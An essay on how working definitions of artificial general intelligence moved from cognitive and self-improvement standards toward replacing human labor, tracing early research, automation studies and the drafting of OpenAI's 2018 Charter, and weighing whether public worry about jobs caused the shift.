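# How the working definition of AGI moved toward replacing human labor, and whether public worry about jobs moved it

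## What AGI means and what it would take to show the meaning changed

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, commonly means a hypothetical AI system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, according to *AGI*, an explainer from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The term came into use in the early 2000s, when researchers wanted to distinguish this goal from "narrow" AI, their word for programs that each do one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Several of the largest AI companies now say they are trying to build AGI.

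Breadth and level of ability are separate measures. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. People who talk about AGI differ on how much breadth and ability it requires, and mostly do not say what they are assuming. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), this causes much of the confusion over whether AGI is here, near or even possible.

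When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought AGI had arrived but left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that month that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, so nobody could check either statement.

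### Four families of definition

Definitions of AGI can be sorted by what would count as achieving it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts a collection of them this way, and a coarser version of that sorting gives four families.

A cognitive definition of AGI is based on the range and level of a system's mental abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult."

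A self-improvement definition counts a system as AGI if it can do AI research and so build better successors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, describes one such threshold, at which systems automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, which would speed up every later gain. The study lists the automation of scientific research in general as a separate definition, but the two are similar because both define AGI by open-ended discovery.

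Under a labor definition, AGI is a system that can do most or all of the work people are paid for. The best-known wording is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

A profit definition goes by the money a system can earn, as in the $100 billion test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on.

Real definitions mix these elements. OpenAI's charter, for example, includes the words "highly autonomous," which have nothing to do with pay. Aguilera Briones sensibly files a mixed definition under its main unit of achievement and flags it as a hybrid. The families also overlap in substance. AI research is paid work, so a system that could do *all* paid work could also build its successors, while one that could do only *most* of it might not be able to. A few definitions are based on consequences larger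 than one company's earnings. METR mentions growth of 10 percent in world output, and Sarma and colleagues describe "transformative AI," which would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These definitions are closest to the profit family because they are based on what happens in the world and don't specify what the system can do.

For a long time the differences between definitions of AGI had little practical importance. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares AGI to a cloud. From far away, a person could point at it and everyone would look in roughly the right direction. But AI has developed unevenly, and systems are now far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. The technology writer Jasmine Sun notes in *agi (disambiguation)* that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letters in "strawberry." If AI had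 progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a human, one system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. An uneven system may satisfy one family of definitions years before another, so serious people can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI is already here or a decade off.

Toner advises dropping the term "AGI" and naming the specific milestone instead. Two of the milestones Toner suggests are fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as a human, which could permanently eliminate jobs. These roughly correspond to the self-improvement and labor families of definitions, which come with quite different warnings.

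### What makes a definition operational

A definition is operational if it specifies an observation that would settle whether the thing is present. Alan Turing gave the classic example. Aguilera Briones recounts that Turing found the question of whether machines can think too ill-defined to answer and replaced it with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Even critics who reject the game as a measure of thought can agree on who won.

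"Human-level intelligence" fails this standard as it stands. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains that people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into a total and no fixed budget of resources for comparing a person with a machine. Anyone who applies the phrase has to settle these questions, and the verdict depends largely on how they do it. Hendrycks and colleagues state their choices openly, so even a reader who dislikes them can see what they are. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which divides human cognition into component abilities, and test AI systems on each one.

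The other three families vary in how easy they are to apply. A profit definition is the easiest, since an auditor could check whether it had been met. It is also the least informative about the system, because a company could earn a fortune from a popular product of modest ability, while a far more capable system would earn nothing if its owner kept it in-house. The charter's wording is looser. Sarma and colleagues observe that it does not specify which tasks qualify or how much "most" is. METR tightens it by reserving the term for AI that could take over nearly all non-manual work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last months, but someone still has to choose the occupations and judge the results. A self-improvement definition is hard for outsiders to apply because the evidence on how much AI research AI systems are doing is inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues expect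 outsiders' inferences from indirect signals to be much less reliable.

Aguilera Briones shows how much the choice of definition can matter by testing one claim against several kinds of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under a definition based on task performance, but not under a psychometric definition or one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI had actually substituted for labor. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise works better as an illustration than as a measurement.

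An operational definition can still be the wrong one. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* reports that researchers dispute whether the ability to replace human workers is the right criterion for AGI, and that there is no agreed test for it.

### Tasks, jobs and the lag before adoption

Labor definitions are also ambiguous because "work" can refer to tasks or to jobs. A task is a single piece of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks," and the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how costly it is to pull the bundle apart. A talk summary from Princeton that draws on their work gives radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, warned that machines would displace radiologists, but the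 specialty is still among the best paid in medicine and is hiring at record rates. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult with surgeons and decide the hard cases.

Replacing a worker also differs from helping one, and both can happen within a single job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, describe a data scientist whose work has five steps: define the business question, find the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present the findings. Suppose the data scientist does the first and last steps by hand and gives AI the middle three, checking only the draft report. Demirer and colleagues call the drafting step *augmented* because a person verifies the output. They call the two steps before it *automated* because the AI moves on to the next step without anyone checking the results. The data scientist still has a job even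 though AI carries out three of the five steps.

The same model explains why a list of what AI does well is a poor guide to which tasks employers will give it. Checking the report takes about as much effort whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do better, to avoid adding another check. It may also keep a person on a step that AI could do, because the steps before and after it need a person.

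Garicano and colleagues argue that the effect on the worker depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks bundled into a job. If separating them costs little, AI takes over some of them and the job narrows, which can reduce employment if customers do not buy much more when the price falls. If it costs a lot, AI improves the worker's performance and the worker stays. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the tasks AI can do, since the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear.

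Adoption lag is the time between a system being able to do a job and employers using it for that job. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it; businesses build it into products and workflows; and its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will be as slow, because software spreads over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Still, Fortune (2026) described research by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, based on usage records from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which found that actual use of AI at work was a fraction of what the tools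 could feasibly do in most sectors.

Even full adoption of AI does not determine what happens to workers. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, list several ways clients might respond when AI can do part of a job. A client may do that part with AI and stop paying anyone for it, buy more because the price has dropped, or start paying for new work such as evaluating AI output.

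The labor definition of AGI and worry about jobs therefore concern different facts. "Outperform humans" describes ability. A system could meet that standard while unemployment stayed flat, and AI that falls short of every definition of AGI could still cause widespread layoffs.

### The claim and the evidence that would bear on it

Sun's history of the term concludes that definitions have "inched toward the measurable, practical, and achievable," with more emphasis on performance in human jobs and less on consciousness, agency, self-improvement or the ability to generalize to anything new. A stronger version of that story adds a date and a cause. It makes three claims:

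1. The common definition of AGI moved from self-improvement and open-ended research to labor.
2. It moved once AI systems had economic effects.
3. Public worry about jobs was the cause.

Knowing whether one of these is true does not settle the next, and the available documents differ in what they can show. A charter shows what a company chose to say about itself on a given date, a contract shows which terms it accepted as binding, and a safety policy shows which abilities it promised to act on. The wording of an expert survey shows what the organizers believed researchers could answer, and a test shows what its makers were able to score. News coverage shows which meaning reached general readers. A poll shows what people fear, which may be unrelated to what they think AGI means.

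The evidence for the first claim is a series of dated definitions, which need to come from comparable sources. Comparing an early futurist's definition with a company's recent one may show only that futurists and companies differ. A change in wording by the same author or institution is much stronger evidence. Because the claim concerns the *common* definition, how often a wording appears matters as well as when it first appeared. A long record of labor definitions from before the supposed change would mean that the change was considerably smaller. The direction of the change is also open to dispute. Musser agrees that the meaning has shifted, but in a different direction. He reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or consciousness. If both observers are right, they have probably been listening to different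 audiences.

The second claim depends on the order of events, which depends largely on the date assigned to "economic effects." That date could be the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the first measurable fall in demand for some kind of work, or a visible change in national employment. A labor definition written before all three cannot have been a response to any of them, though it could have become popular because of them.

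The hardest part is showing that public worry about jobs caused the change. Worry would have to rise before the wording changed, but that alone would prove little, since much else was changing in the same years. The reasons people gave when they changed a definition are more direct evidence, though they deserve less weight when those people stood to gain from the change. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, what they stand to gain and who has the authority to revise it. If worry about jobs drove the change, companies should also have used labor wording earlier and more often with voters and legislators than with researchers or each other.

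Rival explanations predict other patterns. Sun records two, that companies turned from research to selling products and that they diluted the definition to fit the models they already had. Evidence for the first should appear in dealings with investors and business partners, and evidence for the second in definitions that get easier to meet as new models come out. A third possibility is that people who needed something measurable chose work because it is easier to observe than thought. In that case, the labor wording should appear early in surveys and tests, with ambiguity given as the reason. The definition may even have influenced public worry, because a company that announces a plan to outperform people at most paid work gives them a reason to fear for their jobs. A later poll would then reflect an effect of the definition.

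## Definitions in research papers before 2018

Early researchers wrote about both jobs and machines that build better machines, which is evidence against the view that the meaning of AGI moved from self-improvement to labor. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a chronological table of definitions, begins in 1947 with Alan Turing. He told the London Mathematical Society that a planned computer could do "any job that could be done by a human computer," which then meant a person employed to calculate. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They hoped to make machines solve problems "now reserved for humans, and improve themselves."

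### Good's explosion and Simon's forecast

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965, the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." This definition is cognitive, and Good inferred self-improvement from it in the next sentence. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. A system that was brilliant at designing machines but hopeless at everything else would meet a definition of AGI based on self-improvement, but not Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

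B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if such a machine could be built at all, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He suggested that it would be worth a "megakeynes," a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, which an earlier estimate had put at 100,000 million pounds or more. He admitted that this value could be positive or negative and that the human race might become redundant. Good saw the end of work as a consequence of machines improving themselves. He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that after the explosion machines would handle all the problems of science and technology and "it will no longer be necessary for people to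 work."

The other text is a forecast by Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers often cite Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* as the source, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates the forecast to 1960. Good's 1965 paper also grew out of earlier work, including talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, so neither idea is meaningfully older than the other.

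Simon did not expect machines to take all the jobs, although his sentence reads like a labor definition of AGI. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, explains that Simon relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Simon expected bookkeepers to become a smaller share of employees and stenographers a larger one, even though computers would beat both. He thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work on rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, and he wrote that this "says nothing of how we shall use them."

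People were already worried about jobs. Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer conjectural. That worry may have influenced Simon, but Langlois records a more immediate reason for him to write about work. The editors of a volume for a business school's tenth anniversary had asked him whether machines would manage the corporation.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was about "expert systems," programs that did one specialized task. The computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Researchers who still wanted to build machines with broad ability came to need a name that distinguished their goal from these narrow programs.

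### How AGI got its name

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" was in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war that Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. The paper argued that new technologies would have effects far beyond what the Pentagon was planning for. It described AI systems at least as complex and fast as the brain that could learn and use general knowledge, and that would be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that had until then required a person's intelligence. These systems had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or factory, flying an airplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or built like a brain.

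Gubrud's definition of AGI, the earliest known, is partly about labor. It compares the system with the human brain, but its practical standard is whether the system can take a person's place at work. Gubrud was concerned with military strategy, and his definition does not include self-improvement. AI researchers did not notice the paper at the time, so it probably did not shape later usage. It shows, however, that someone could define AGI in terms of labor without a recent wave of layoffs or a product to sell.

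The name that caught on, "artificial general intelligence," came from a search for a book title. Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad capabilities at or beyond the human level. He thought their working title, "Real AI," was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed the name. Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI," but its natural opposite, "weak AI," seemed insulting to people who built existing systems. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would actually have a mind. An advantage of "general" was that it brought to mind the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned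 only years later that Gubrud had used the term earlier.

The book came out in 2005. Its definition, as reproduced in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. It contrasts such systems with narrow AI, such as programs for playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. Kurzweil had made a similar distinction. Goertzel and Legg wanted the name to distinguish systems that could learn a new field from systems built for a single field, so a chess program that beat every human still counted as narrow.

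The definition mentions neither building successors nor doing paid work. In 2011 Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI, described an emerging consensus that "the missing characteristic is generality." Many people in this circle expected general intelligence to lead to self-improvement, as Good had, but they treated self-improvement as a likely consequence of AGI rather than part of its definition.

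### Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence

Legg went on to look for a mathematical definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions that experts had given and settled on a common core, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They expressed it as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

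The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent: any rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ (mu) is an environment: a rule that takes the same kind of history and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Chess is one environment, and guessing the result of coin tosses is another.
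- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
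- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter limit the total reward an environment can give so that they don't have to pick one discount rate for all agents. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the quick agent has about 900 and the explorer has 936. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get, and the limit requires each environment to build that weighting into its rewards.

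The sum needs weights because it covers infinitely many environments and would not stay finite if each had the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with a question from IQ tests, "What number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" Almost everyone answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligent person prefers the simpler rule. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that, on average, also prefer simpler rules.

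For example, suppose the sum covers only two environments, with complexities 1 and 2, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. An agent that scores 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 in both gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The specialist gets the higher total only because its one skill is in the simpler environment, which has more weight. This may seem odd for a measure of general intelligence. If the specialist's two scores were reversed, it would get 0.25, less than the other agent.

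IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It played chess superbly but could do nothing in other environments, and the measure gives chess little weight because it is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because that program can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. Their measure puts into mathematical form the distinction between general and narrow AI that Goertzel and Legg had wanted the name "AGI" to express.

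The ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the two environments in the toy case had equal weights, the specialist and the all-rounder would tie. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the measure a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. Complexity depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language in which program length is measured. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing it can change the relative intelligence of agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones.

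Legg and Hutter's measure also has no threshold at which a system becomes AGI. It places every agent on one scale, from agents that act at random to a theoretical ideal called AIXI. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans fall on this scale. They wonder whether people score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

No one can calculate Legg and Hutter's intelligence score, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. They say they are offering a definition, not a practical test, and defend this choice by comparing intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that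 tests can only approximate it. This is a reasonable defense for a theory, but a company, court or voter who wants to know whether AGI has arrived needs something to observe.

### Nilsson's employment test

In the 2005 article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the conversation-based Turing test with an "employment test." To pass, AI programs would have to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform acceptably.

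To score a system on Nilsson's employment test, an evaluator would list jobs, decide whether the system can do each one acceptably, and divide the number of passes by the number of jobs. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. If the list had only these five jobs, a system that could do all of them except the cleaning would score 80 percent.

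Nilsson reasoned that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, and that the jobs they are employed in are among those things. Jobs also cover a wider range of activities than the conversation in the Turing test, including physical work. The fraction of jobs a machine can do shows partial progress, unlike a verdict on whether it fooled the judge. But someone has to decide what counts as acceptable performance, and whether a job held by three million people counts the same as one held by three thousand.

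The score also doesn't measure whether one system does all the jobs. A thousand narrow programs, each built for a single occupation, could together get a perfect score. Nilsson instead argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn or be taught any of the thousands of jobs people do. This is close to what Goertzel and Legg meant by AGI, but Nilsson recommended it as a way to pass the test, and it does not affect the score.

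In 2012, after a workshop on a shared roadmap, a group of AGI researchers adopted Nilsson's goal as a pragmatic one. They thought human intelligence was too varied for anyone to build a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of progress toward AGI, and that a high-level goal was the best they could agree on. They gave measurement as their reason for choosing labor, which supports one of the rival explanations for why labor definitions later became popular.

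### One system under both measures

A hypothetical AI system, trained thoroughly for office work, can do six of the ten jobs on a list acceptably but cannot learn anything new after delivery. For comparison, a tiny program can only play a two-button game, which rewards the player for pressing a different button from last time.

The toy version of Legg and Hutter's measure has two environments. In this example, the button game has complexity 1 and office work has complexity 2. The office system earns 0.6 at office work and 0 at the game, because nobody trained it to switch buttons. The small program earns 1 at the game and 0 at office work.

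| | Employment test | Universal intelligence (toy version) |
|---|---|---|
| Office system | 6 of 10 jobs = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 |
| Button-switching program | 0 of 10 jobs = 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5 |

The two measures rank the systems in opposite orders. With realistic numbers, the office would count for far less, because describing it takes many more bits than describing a button game, and each extra bit halves its weight. The button program would also lose its lead over other agents, since the full measure includes many simple games it cannot play. A modest general learner could still score far higher than the office system.

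An employer would care about a system that can do office work and ignore one whose strength is learning. Someone worried about a machine that could adapt to situations its makers never foresaw might do the reverse. The labor and cognitive definitions give different results for a system that has a great deal of skill but little ability to acquire more. They would give much more similar results for a system that could learn any job from scratch, because it would have to be good at learning in general. Both definitions were in print by 2007, so the later contest between them was already present in the research literature. They appeared two years apart, with no shift in public opinion in between.

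### Automation worry after 2013

People had long feared automation. Keynes in the 1930s and the economist Wassily Leontief in the 1980s both predicted that machines would eventually replace most human labor. Fear rose again after *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 working paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. News outlets around the world reported that the paper had found 47 percent of American jobs to be at risk.

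Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations from a US government database that describes what each involves. At a workshop with machine-learning researchers, they labeled 70 of the occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They chose nine features from the database that they expected to be hard for machines, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model to the 70 labeled occupations and used it to estimate, from those features, the probability that each of the 702 could be automated. They classified occupations above 70 percent as high risk, and 47 percent of US workers were in these occupations. Frey and Osborne thought it might be technically possible to automate these jobs within "a decade or two," but they did not try to predict how many would actually disappear.

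The main criticism of Frey and Osborne was that they had treated each occupation as a single unit. In a 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey in which individual workers reported the tasks they did. People with the same job title did quite different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of being automatable, for example, but only about a quarter of these clerks did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Using tasks instead of job titles, Arntz and her colleagues estimated that 9 percent of jobs across 21 OECD countries were at high risk. In a later OECD study covering 32 countries, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put the figure at 14 percent. The gap between 9 percent and Frey and Osborne's 47 percent comes largely from the distinction between tasks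 and jobs, which also makes labor definitions of AGI ambiguous.

Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure resembles a forecast of Nilsson's fraction, with each occupation weighted by its number of workers. But they did not require one machine to do all the work, so narrow systems could account for the whole figure. Even if correct, it therefore does not indicate when AGI would arrive.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark listed the question of which jobs machines would take over, and in what order, among short-term priorities. They put the control of much more capable systems under long-term priorities and did not define those systems by job losses. The best-known public warnings of those years, from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, were mainly about AI destroying humanity.

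Nilsson wrote eight years before the study, the AGI roadmap group wrote a year before it, and an expert survey that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 had already defined its milestone by human professions. Worry about automation after 2013 therefore could not have produced any of these wordings, but it could have made them more popular. OpenAI wrote its own labor definition in 2018, when the 47 percent figure had been in circulation for more than four years.

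## Definitions in company charters and mission statements

OpenAI was a nonprofit research lab with nothing to sell when its Charter, published on April 9, 2018, defined AGI by "economically valuable work," so no OpenAI product could have eliminated anyone's job. Its best-known system played a video game, Dota 2. In a court filing against Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, OpenAI (2025) dates its first GPT language model to the middle of 2018 and GPT-3 to June 2020. ChatGPT followed in 2022. In March 2019, Sam Altman, now the chief executive, emailed Musk a draft announcement describing a company that would focus on new technology, "not commercial products," and hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built safe AGI.

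### From intellectual tasks to paid work

OpenAI's founding statement (2015) used a cognitive standard. It described the AI of the day as impressive but narrow and predicted that in the extreme case systems would "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task." It called this "human-level AI" and did not use the term AGI. The statement, which OpenAI wrote for the public and for researchers it hoped to attract, did not mention jobs.

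OpenAI published the Charter 28 months later, and its definition moved from cognitive ability to labor. The same organization wrote both texts, so the change of wording is good evidence of a real shift. But it is not the shift the hypothesis describes, because self-improvement was not part of OpenAI's public definition in 2015.

Companies can revise their web pages, so the current copies are imperfect evidence of what they first published. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced OpenAI's founding statement on the day it came out. In that copy, OpenAI hoped AI would be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely," but its current copy has only "as possible." Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached the full text of the Charter to his testimony for a congressional hearing on April 18, 2018 (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). The definition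 of AGI in that copy matches the one on OpenAI's site.

### What each phrase leaves open

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so applying this commitment depends on the definition of AGI.

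"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to direct every step, but it does not specify how much direction is too much. An AI agent that works alone for a week and then waits for a manager to approve the result is autonomous if the term means working for a long time without supervision, but not if it means acting without permission. A company could keep a very capable system from qualifying by supervising it closely. The word "systems" is also ambiguous, so a large collection of specialized programs might qualify, as it would under Nilsson's employment test. The 2019 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used the Charter's wording but made it singular, "a highly autonomous system," as Lopatto and Field reported from the Musk trial.

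"Outperform humans" does not specify whether the comparison is with the average adult, the average person in that occupation or the best. Performance can also be measured in several ways. Suppose a translation program makes slightly more mistakes than a professional but costs a hundredth as much. Clients might give it most of their documents, and translators would then lose work to a program that does not meet the definition if performance means quality.

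The word "most" has the problem that Sarma and colleagues pointed out, and the choice of unit can determine whether a system counts as AGI. An economy might have 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each, 30 nurses who earn $60,000 each and 10 surgeons who earn $300,000 each. A system that outperforms only the clerks covers 60 percent of the workers, but only one of the three occupations and about 27 percent of all wages. It is AGI if the evaluator counts workers, but falls well short if the evaluator counts occupations or pay.

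"Economically valuable work" has no exception for manual labor, so a system that could do every office job but had no robot body might not qualify as AGI. The phrase also leaves open whether unpaid work, such as caring for a parent, has economic value, and when that value should be measured. The timing matters because once machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price tends to fall, and more of the money goes to work machines still cannot do. An evaluator who uses current prices will therefore find the standard harder to meet as machines improve, while one who uses a fixed list of jobs from 2018 will be judging systems by an outdated economy.

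The definition also gives AI research no special status. AI researchers are a tiny share of the workforce, so a system that could design its own successors but not do most other jobs would not be AGI under the Charter, though it would be under a definition based on self-improvement.

Some early readers took the Charter to be about machine intelligence rather than labor. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published the day after the Charter, quoted the definition and explained that OpenAI "wants to make machines smarter than people."

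### How OpenAI chose the wording

The most informative evidence is an email Altman sent Musk on April 2, 2018, with a draft of the Charter. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically-valuable creative work." Musk replied within the hour that it sounded fine. OpenAI removed the word "creative" before publishing the Charter a week later.

The draft limited the definition to creative work, which would have left out much clerical and manual labor and put more weight on research, design and invention. Deleting the word "creative" therefore moved the definition further toward replacing human labor. The emails do not explain why the word was included or removed. The change may not have been Altman's idea, since OpenAI credits "feedback from many people internal and external" for the strategy in the Charter.

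The draft is some evidence that worry about jobs did not produce the wording. In the years after Frey and Osborne's study, that worry was mainly about routine work, and Frey and Osborne had treated originality as hard to automate. Someone who started from the fear of mass unemployment would therefore have had little reason to single out creative work, though someone trying to describe a very high level of ability might well have done so.

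OpenAI knew that people were worried about jobs. Clark made the workforce one of three main topics in the testimony and cited widely varying forecasts. The World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs and create 2 million by 2020, while the research firm Gartner expected 1.8 million lost and 2.3 million gained. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that 400 million to 800 million jobs would be lost by 2030 and 555 million to 890 million created. Clark asked for more spending on retraining and warned that unequal gains would feed political extremism.

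Clark's testimony to legislators covered job losses and had the Charter attached, but its discussion of the workforce did not mention the Charter's definition of AGI. Clark presented the Charter as an example of a company publicly committing itself to standards. The Charter itself does not mention unemployment. The closest it comes is the statement that AI "will have broad societal impact before AGI," which implies that some of the disruption would come before a system met the definition.

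The need to raise money is a more plausible influence, though the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI's leaders were trying to raise far more than donors had given, and they later estimated that developing AGI would take $10 billion. On March 25, 2018, eight days before Altman sent the draft, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, described a plan for four or five large companies to invest. Their returns would be capped at 50 times their investment if OpenAI reached "some semblance of money-making AGI." A definition based on economic value would have suited talks with such investors. But the founders were also telling each other that they had to keep the "moral high ground," and nobody in the emails connects the definition with investors.

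Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, but press accounts of the testimony do not give the missing reason. Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Greg Brockman, another co-founder, described "intense" discussions in the fall of 2017 about how to pay for AGI's development, according to Local News Matters. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, did mention job displacement, listing it among AI's dangers along with discrimination and misinformation (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

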